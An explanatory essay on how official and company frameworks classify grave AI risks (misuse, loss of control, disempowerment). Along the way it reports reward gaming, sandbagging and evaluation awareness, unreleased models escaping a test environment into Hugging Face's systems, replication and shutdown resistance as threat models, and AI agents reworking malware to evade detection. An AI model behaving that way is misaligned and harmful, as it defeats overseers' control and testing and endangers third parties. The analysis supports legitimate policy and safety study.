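# Classifying AI risks into disempowerment, loss of control and misuse

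## What do the categories mean, and where did they come from?

Governments, AI companies and researchers sort the gravest risks of AI into a few categories, three of which recur often. A risk category is a group of possible harms that a document treats together because they share a cause, a means or an outcome. *Misuse* is harm that a person or group intentionally uses AI to cause, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *Human disempowerment* is people in general losing the power to shape their future, suddenly or gradually, to AI systems or to a few people who control them.

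In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, discovered that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thousands of messages over several weeks, all sent to the company's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones block such requests. Anthropic judged that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. The company does not claim that the researcher meant harm, since the same findings could help health authorities spot a dangerous strain early. By the definition above, this is therefore only a possible case of biological misuse.

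That distinction is easy to lose. In the CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reported that the company had found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic itself described most of them as ordinary civilian science.

The intent is much clearer in a cyber case from the same report. Hackers Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Such groups normally write a tool, use it until security firms learn to recognise it, and then build a new one at some expense. This group had AI agents check whether security products flagged its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the code until nothing flagged it.

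A common illustration of loss of control is an AI agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, cites this as a clear case of a system meeting its goal as written but not as intended. The programmers could stop the game, but the worry is about a far more capable system with an equally unintended goal. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) lists the means such a system might use: manipulating people, breaking into computers for money and processing power, and copying itself across networks. At the time, the government called this prospect hypothetical and "hotly disputed".

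Disempowerment can happen without a break-in. In a second scenario from the same paper, organisations hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or does the job better. Production comes to depend on these systems, putting people back in charge becomes harder, and society changes in ways that do not serve its long-term interests, though no developer intended this. The UK government compared the difficulty of stopping such a process, even once many people can see it, to that of stopping climate change. Organisations are already handing more decisions to AI, even though recommendation algorithms have increased the consumption of extremist content and medical software has misdiagnosed patients.

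### A few working terms

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. In Hadshar's threat model for an AI takeover, some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous; some of those develop goals that conflict with human goals; some of these misaligned systems seek power to reach their goals; and people end up permanently disempowered. Separating the steps lets a critic challenge one without having to answer the whole argument. In 2023 Hadshar found many observed examples of systems gaming their goals, as the boat did, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. The case for that step rested mostly on conceptual argument.

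*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It can happen when developers specify the goal badly. For example, a health-care screening system from 2019, which Hadshar also discusses, predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one perfectly in training but differs from it in use, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

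Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, and people often confuse the two. A biased screening program is misaligned, but a hospital that can withdraw it has not lost control. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment. The UK government pointed out that a malicious person could give a capable system the objective of preserving itself, and the system would then resist control because it was told to.

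*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. In one of its cases, criminals whom it links to the ShinyHunters extortion group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. This gives an idea of the attack's speed and scale, but measuring uplift also requires knowing what the same people would have managed without AI, which nobody observes directly. In 2023 the UK government complained that studies of uplift in biology had not yet controlled for what a person could find with an ordinary web search.

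*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and usually describes weapons. Developers build safeguards around this category. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on protections aimed narrowly at requests for help with CBRN weapons.

### Accidents, misuse and what lies behind them

Before 2019, writers on AI risk mostly sorted risks into two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, such as forging video for political disruption or building drones that recognise a target and carry a bomb to it. Accidents meant systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. People worried about misuse discussed whether researchers should submit sensitive work for review before publishing it, while those worried about accidents tried to make systems easier to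 interpret and less likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain often starts much earlier, which gives governments more places to intervene.

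Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. According to one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. The trains worked as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example is enough to show that a technology can do great harm without an accident or misuse.

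AI could work the same way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track hidden missiles and submarines, a state that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this is. They also listed slower effects of the same kind, including monopolies, worker displacement and the erosion of privacy.

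Causation can also run the other way, with competition making a machine less safe. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

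Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a risk would fall much if one agent behaved differently. If a more cautious engineer or one fewer criminal would make the difference, the older categories of accident and misuse are adequate. If the risk would stay about the same, it is *structural*, meaning that it arises from incentives and competition. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

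The Uber crash meets this test less clearly than the railways do. If one engineer had insisted on keeping the brake, the person who was killed might be alive. The case does support the claim that the next engineer and the next company would have faced the same pressure to make the same trade. The crash was an accident that also had structural causes, which shows why Zwetsloot and Dafoe spoke of a structural perspective to use alongside the other two rather than a third category.

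### Two headings at Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government brought about 100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named two categories of risk as the summit's focus. One was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using new AI capabilities to carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, which the document linked to advanced systems that people would want "aligned with our values and intentions".

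Misuse changed little from the older division, though a UK government announcement narrowed it to misuse by non-state actors, whereas suspected state groups figure prominently in Anthropic's cases from 2026. Accidents changed much more, because loss of control covers only what advanced systems might do. A crash like Uber's therefore fits under neither misuse nor loss of control. The structural perspective has no category of its own, but it appears in the discussion paper's list of cross-cutting risk factors. There the UK government warned that developers racing one another may underinvest in safety, and that a company has too little reason to prevent harms that fall mostly on others.

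The organisers said they chose only two categories because they wanted to cover the harms most likely to appear first in the most capable general-purpose models. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were better handled by existing processes at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere. Because this choice divided work between institutions, it is not evidence about which harms are worse, and not everyone at the summit accepted the ranking it implied. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a record of the first day's roundtables, shows separate sessions on misuse, loss of control and the integration of AI into society. The session on integration described known AI systems as posing "an existential threat to democracy". The loss-of-control session was more guarded, finding that current models were relatively easy to control and that there was not enough evidence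 to rule out an existential threat from future ones. In the chair's closing statement, however, the UK government reported that participants saw misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing".

### How disempowerment became a category

In 2023, nobody listed disempowerment as its own category of AI risk, because it was treated as an outcome of loss of control. In the threat model that Hadshar reviewed that year, AI systems with the wrong goals seize power and disempower humanity. Anyone working to prevent loss of control was therefore also working to prevent disempowerment, so a separate category would have looked redundant.

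The slow scenario in the UK government's discussion paper fits that arrangement badly, because it reaches a similar end without a takeover. People give control away for ordinary commercial reasons. The government still classed it as loss of control, which it said could happen either because people hand control over or because AI systems take it. Hadshar mentioned in a footnote that some scholars had proposed a further path to catastrophe, through the interaction of many agents. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues named the slow form gradual disempowerment and argued that it is a danger in its own right. Power concentration, in which a small group gains extreme power through AI, is also hard to fit into the category, because most people lose power to other people and the AI systems may still follow instructions perfectly.

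Official classifications have also moved some way towards separating loss of control from threats to human autonomy, which the 2023 paper did not clearly distinguish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) is the latest in a series of reviews mandated by the governments at Bletchley, and Bengio led more than 100 experts in producing it. The law blog Inside Privacy summarises the report's three categories as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which in the report means broad social harm from widespread use. The report puts loss of control under malfunctions, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks.

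### What hangs on the grouping

When officials classify a danger as misuse, they tend to consult people who have worked on other dual-use technologies, especially biotechnology. When they classify it as an accident, they tend to consult machine-learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to consult social scientists and historians as well, since many of them study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them. They also wanted different remedies. A risk that no single company or country can lower alone requires a shared rule, and they cited the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as signs that rivals can sometimes agree on one.

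Safeguards also follow the grouping closely, down to the threat model within a category. Anthropic built its biological filter to stop novices from getting help with known weapons capable of catastrophe. In two of its 2026 cases, researchers on state-supported programmes used Claude to work on venoms and toxins that could yield either medicines or poisons. The filter let most of this work through, which the company says was by design. The users were not novices, the compounds were new, and software cannot reliably infer a scientist's intent from a technical question. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has reason to trust. This safeguard addresses a different threat model from the filter's, though both fall under biological misuse.

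The categories also help identify who has to act. For misuse, that is the user and the company that can cut the user off. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists in regions where the company offers no service. Some of the scientists wanted help with research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The operator was back within days, and the platform's developer then changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test this is partly a structural problem, because the requests moved to other companies when one developer tightened its rules. How far the danger fell depends on how good those other models are at biology, which Anthropic doesn't control.

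## Which categories do official documents use, and how do they choose them?

Almost every official list of grave AI risks includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most also include loss of control, though often only in part or under another name. Most leave out human disempowerment, and those that touch on it don't require anyone to measure it.

The broadest lists come from documents with no legal force. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) lists four risks under malicious use: crime that relies on AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks, meaning broad social harms, include effects on jobs and human autonomy. The report summarises evidence for governments, so a risk did not have to reach a set number of deaths to get a chapter.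 The chapter on autonomy comes closest to disempowerment, but it is mainly about individuals, for example whether people who rely on AI think less critically. People could still think critically and be disempowered because their country no longer needed their labour or consent.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, is also guidance rather than law. The framework sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its use or further downstream in society. These risks include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the use of AI in cyberattacks, loss of human control and effects on employment. Because the list is so long, it gives little indication on its own of which risks the Chinese government fears most.

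The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which obliges them to assess four specific risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include concentration of power, which is a form of disempowerment. However, each company judges for itself whether that risk is systemic.

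American states set a threshold of harm and a short list of ways to cause it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or committing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

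That last condition narrows the cyber category. The suspected Russian group that used Claude to rebuild its malware was directing the work, so even a highly destructive attack of that kind might not count. California's legislators set no such condition for biological weapons, so AI help to a human is enough to count in that category.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislators passed in June 2025, had a similar structure but used the term "critical harm". It defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026.

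AI companies keep their own lists of risks, and OpenAI has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has the same four headings as the EU code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the company's own models, and automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) covers CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated research, and models that might use their reasoning to evade human control.

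| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Human disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, as human autonomy |
| China's framework 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part, as effects on jobs |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Power concentration, as an optional example |
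| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only without human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Only as an autonomous crime | Only as an autonomous crime | No | No |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical | Yes | As AI self-improvement | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Biological and chemical | No | As sabotage and automated research | No | No |
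| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | As misalignment and automated research | Yes | No |

### How a risk gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI has written down its rules for adding a category, which makes its choices easier to check than most. Since April 2025, it has required a capability to create a risk that passes five tests before it calls that capability a Tracked Category. OpenAI credits a similar framework from Meta as one source of the tests.

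The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. It must be *measurable*, so that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm. It is *severe* if a believable threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It is *net new* if nobody could have used the tools of about 2021 to cause the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. Finally, it must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

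If a capability meets all five criteria, OpenAI runs a full set of measurements on it before each major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. A capability that doesn't meet all five, but might still contribute to severe harm, can become a Research Category, where the company works on better threat models and tests. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (doing worse in a safety test than in real use), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

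Choosing the categories takes judgment, so two honest groups could apply the same five tests and produce different lists. OpenAI takes advice from outside experts and the US government, but its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the threat models. Top management then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

### The tests applied to four dangers

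Biological misuse is the risk that most clearly meets OpenAI's criteria. A model could give someone with basic technical training enough help to make a known biological weapon, which would make attacks by small groups more frequent. OpenAI can test for this with expert-written questions on five stages of making such a weapon, from the first idea to its release, including how to fix failed laboratory procedures. The company estimates that a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones could kill millions.

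Biological weapons pass the net-new test less clearly, since states made them long before 2021. But OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it involves a new kind of attacker, and a novice with a biological weapon would be one. These weapons pass the last test more easily because nobody can recall a released virus, even though an epidemic takes months to unfold.

OpenAI tracked nuclear weapons along with the other CBRN threats until 2025, when it moved them to its Research Categories. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working bomb is secret, so the company cannot fully study the threat outside a classified setting, and an attacker would still need fissile material and special equipment. The change therefore reflects what OpenAI can test and how hard the remaining steps are, not a judgement that a nuclear explosion matters less than a cyberattack.

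Cyber misuse meets the criteria only on a looser reading. It is fairly easy to measure, because testers can give a model real software and see whether it finds and exploits the flaws. Severity and novelty are harder to establish at OpenAI's lower threshold, High, where the worry is that models will automate and scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks" and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Because such attacks already exist, the risk counts as net new only because the criteria allow for scale and cost. At the upper threshold, Critical, a model could break into many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI does describe a catastrophe, such as one person hacking military or industrial systems.

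OpenAI also tracks cyber skills because a model that is good at hacking and can work for a long time unsupervised might get past the company's own monitoring and containment. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The cyber category therefore covers part of loss of control, even though it looks like a misuse category.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control. In 2025, OpenAI split its "model autonomy" category into three. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category because it judged a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities to be plausible, new and possibly impossible to remedy. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and resists shutdown, became Research Categories because OpenAI considered their threat models too immature. Research Categories can still create obligations.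 For example, if a model has reached a High level in any Tracked Category and is also found able to act alone for long periods, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment.

Self-improvement is easier to measure than the loss of control it could lead to. One of OpenAI's signs that a model has reached the Critical level is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This measures the speed of research, but faster research doesn't mean that a company has lost control of its models, and a company could lose control of one without any speedup.

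If a model can tell that it is being tested and holds back, which is called sandbagging, the test no longer measures its potential for harm. The risk may then be unmeasurable for the same reason that it is worrying. OpenAI's remedy is to find ways of getting the model's full performance or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper limit. This has become a practical problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which discusses the safety report for OpenAI's latest models, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) highlights the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated.

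In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz had objected to the split when OpenAI made it, arguing that autonomy was already emerging quickly and that a new benchmark suggested models were close to being able to replicate themselves. Mowshowitz considered it hopeless to defend only against moves one can describe in detail, because a sufficiently capable system will find others. The objection has some force against the plausibility test, which requires a path that people can describe in advance. It is weaker as advice, since a company can't easily build a safeguard against something it can't describe.

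Disempowerment does worst on these tests, though how badly depends on its form. If AI systems seized power suddenly, the harm would be severe and probably irremediable, and the Research Categories on autonomy would cover some of the steps leading to it. An AI-assisted takeover of a state by a small group might also pass several tests, but OpenAI's lists have no entry for it. Past coups needed soldiers willing to follow orders, so a coup without them would arguably be net new.

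Gradual disempowerment has difficulty meeting the second test because OpenAI measures what one model can do, usually before release. Whether economies and states still need people depends on how many organisations hand over decisions to AI and whether they can take them back, which examining a single model would not reveal. The models might also have no dangerous capability in OpenAI's sense, since gradual disempowerment requires only systems that do ordinary work cheaply and well.

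Severity is also a problem. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, but people could lose most of their influence while staying alive and healthy, and even while getting richer. The fifth test, which seems the hardest for slow harms to pass, requires a harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable. This process is plainly not instantaneous, but it could still pass if someone showed that no feasible measure could reverse it. That would be hard to show while the process is under way, because there will nearly always be a measure that looks feasible on paper. The harder obstacles are that the process is difficult to measure and that OpenAI's definition of harm leaves out power.

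Mowshowitz makes a related argument about persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its lists in the same revision. He concedes that the fifth test has a sensible purpose, since a company need not prepare in the same way for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But a very persuasive AI could talk people out of wanting to stop it, so a harm that is reversible in theory would be irreversible in practice. The same reasoning applies to gradual disempowerment, because the people who would have to reverse it are losing the means to do so.

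The first version of OpenAI's framework partly guarded against gaps in its list of risks with a category for "unknown unknowns", which Mowshowitz wanted to keep. OpenAI now reviews the list periodically and whenever it learns something significant, which works for dangers that give some warning.

Competition between developers also has no category, though it appears elsewhere in the framework. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" on these grounds. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, competition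 is a structural cause of risk, and OpenAI treats it as an outside condition it may have to adapt to.

### How much harm counts, and in what shape

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for harm than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

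The difference matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cause financial losses and seldom kill. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. That is ten times the level in the Frontier Governance Framework and far below the one in the Preparedness Framework. A company that used only the higher level would prepare only for cyberattacks much worse than any in history. OpenAI says it set the higher level so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

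California's law sets a lower death threshold than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't cover every case the Framework does, because the deaths must come from a single incident. Suppose AI helped different people carry out 100 separate attacks that each killed 40 people. The total of 4,000 deaths would reach the Framework's level, but no single attack would reach the 50 deaths in California's law. OpenAI could also count cases that fall outside its figures, since it offers them as an example of severe harm, whereas the single-incident condition is part of the definition in California's law.

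A legislature has good reasons to limit the law to single incidents. A single incident has a date, a place and usually a culprit, so an official can tell whether a company should have foreseen it and whether the company reported it on time. Without that condition, a developer might have to answer for any harm to which its product contributed slightly over many years.

Definitions that require an incident tend to leave out slow harms. If a country's courts, firms and ministries gradually came to depend on AI systems they could no longer do without, no single incident would mark the change. Definitions also differ in the kinds of loss they count. Falling wages might count as economic damage under the Preparedness Framework, but California's definition counts property damage, which does not include a lost wage or a weaker vote. The EU AI Act's definition is broader, since it includes effects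 on society as a whole and does not require an incident. But the four risks that companies must assess under the EU code do not include a slow loss of human influence.

### What the law adds to a company's list

In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk, and the top level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, without making it a Research Category, because it did not meet the definition of severe harm and many of the remedies had to come from society at large. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, giving its models rules of behaviour, and investigating influence operations.

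In July 2025 the EU code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its own framework. OpenAI listed manipulation again in the Frontier Governance Framework, published the following May. OpenAI (2026) says this document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, chiefly California's law and the EU code, and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the pressure to list it came from Europe.

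OpenAI has only partly restored manipulation as a risk category. It describes three tiers of rising capability for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of learning how to assess the risk. It also argues that measures such as monitoring after release suit many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI added manipulation to the list because of European rules, but it has not yet set a level of risk at which it would have to act.

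OpenAI may well be right about monitoring. Testers can check in advance whether a model can write a persuasive message, but whether a campaign is moving voters depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches. If regulators accept that argument, a risk will no longer need a good pre-release test to be listed. That would remove one of the main obstacles to including gradual disempowerment, which people could also track only after release, and across many companies' products at once.

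Loss of control changed more than manipulation did. The Preparedness Framework covers it through self-improvement and a few related capabilities. In the later document, OpenAI names the outcome itself and takes its definition from two laws. One part, from the EU code, is the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other, from California, is conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The two parts do not quite match, because a model that stole money on a criminal's instructions would fall under loss of control even though it was obeying its user. OpenAI describes its tiers for this category as exploratory too, except for the parts on self-improvement.

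OpenAI's CBRN category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the European and Californian rules do. But the company mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and every example in its upper tiers concerns one of those two. Its explanation for nuclear weapons is almost word for word the one it gave when it stopped tracking them in 2025. A reader who compared only the headings would think the company had reversed that decision.

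Anthropic has also separated its own priorities from its legal duties. Shortly before California's law took effect, it published a compliance framework that covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company's reports on hackers show that it takes them seriously. Readers therefore can't rely on either company's voluntary framework to cover everything it works on, or on its legal document to show what it would choose to measure if no law required it.

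### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its main list of dangers, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023. Two events prompted the rewrite. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

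In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that Astra might already be Critical, and it announced its plans for the framework 11 days later. It named no new categories. It planned to bring monitoring, alignment work and security measures together across training and deployment, and to take better account of the settings in which models operate.

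The Hugging Face breach explains that emphasis. The 2025 framework required most safeguards for a model at the High level to be ready by release, and it required full safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The models that broke out were still in testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so a better list of categories would not have helped much. OpenAI needed to apply its existing list earlier in a model's development and rely less on its own estimates.

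OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the 17 November safety report on its latest models, still uses the three Tracked Categories from 2025 to rate models, although the company is changing what follows from a rating. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released after rating it High for self-improvement.

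Two other documents suggest where the rewrite is heading. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but didn't say whether this would be part of the Preparedness Framework.

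The headings in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, follow the stages of a model's life: research, use inside the company and release to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how the safeguards change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so more depends on whether the model behaves well. Release to the public adds users who may want the model to do harm.

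Arranging risks by stage avoids having to predict whether a disaster will come from a criminal or from the model itself, since the same containment and monitoring can stop both. The older categories still appear within the stages. After release, OpenAI's investigators look for cyber misuse, biological misuse, attempts to copy a model through its outputs, and misbehaviour by the model, according to 日本時事新聞. These searches would not detect disempowerment, such as a ministry handing its decisions to a model that works as intended.

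## How is the case for biological misuse made, and how strong is it?

The case for treating biological misuse as one of the most serious AI risks depends more on how many people an epidemic could kill than on proof that AI has made one much more likely. Current models score far above the average expert on virology tests. But the largest laboratory trial published by February 2026, which used models from mid-2025, found at most a modest benefit for beginners.

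The argument has four premises. Some people want to kill on a very large scale. Most of them cannot make a biological weapon because they lack the skill. AI can supply the skill. A disease that spreads from person to person could keep killing long after its makers lost control of it.

Expected harm per year is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the deaths a success would cause. AI mainly changes the chance of success, though it might also encourage more people to try. Because the factors multiply, a critic needs to show only that one of them is close to zero. But the case can still hold if attempts are few and usually fail, as long as a success would kill enough people.

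Anthropic argues in this second way in its February 2026 Risk Report. It accepts that terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons have been rare and have caused few casualties, but says that even a fairly modest increase in the risk of a pandemic should be a high priority. To show how much harm a pandemic could do, it cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and cut world output by $13.8 trillion compared with earlier forecasts. Covid-19 is good evidence of what a new virus can do once it spreads, but it provides little evidence about whether a terrorist could make one.

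### Help for novices and help for experts

Developers usually set two thresholds, depending on whom the model helps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, calls them CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists such work now requires. OpenAI's High level for biology is similar to CB-1.

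The four premises fit the novice threshold best. Very many people have a science degree, and the worry is that AI could turn a few of them into capable attackers. The expert threshold concerns groups that already have laboratories and trained staff. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A shortage of exceptional scientists might hold those programmes back, but a lack of basic skill doesn't.

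Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has treated its strongest models as if they had passed the lower threshold. This is a precaution, taken because the company could no longer comfortably rule the danger out. Anthropic still says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed the threshold, so a CB-1 rating doesn't mean that anyone has seen a novice succeed.

No Claude model has officially reached the upper threshold, CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as CB-1 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mythos 5.1 had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert was likely to catch. When biology experts rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, the median was 2, meaning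 it saved an expert a meaningful amount of time. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the score for insights that only a world-leading specialist could offer.

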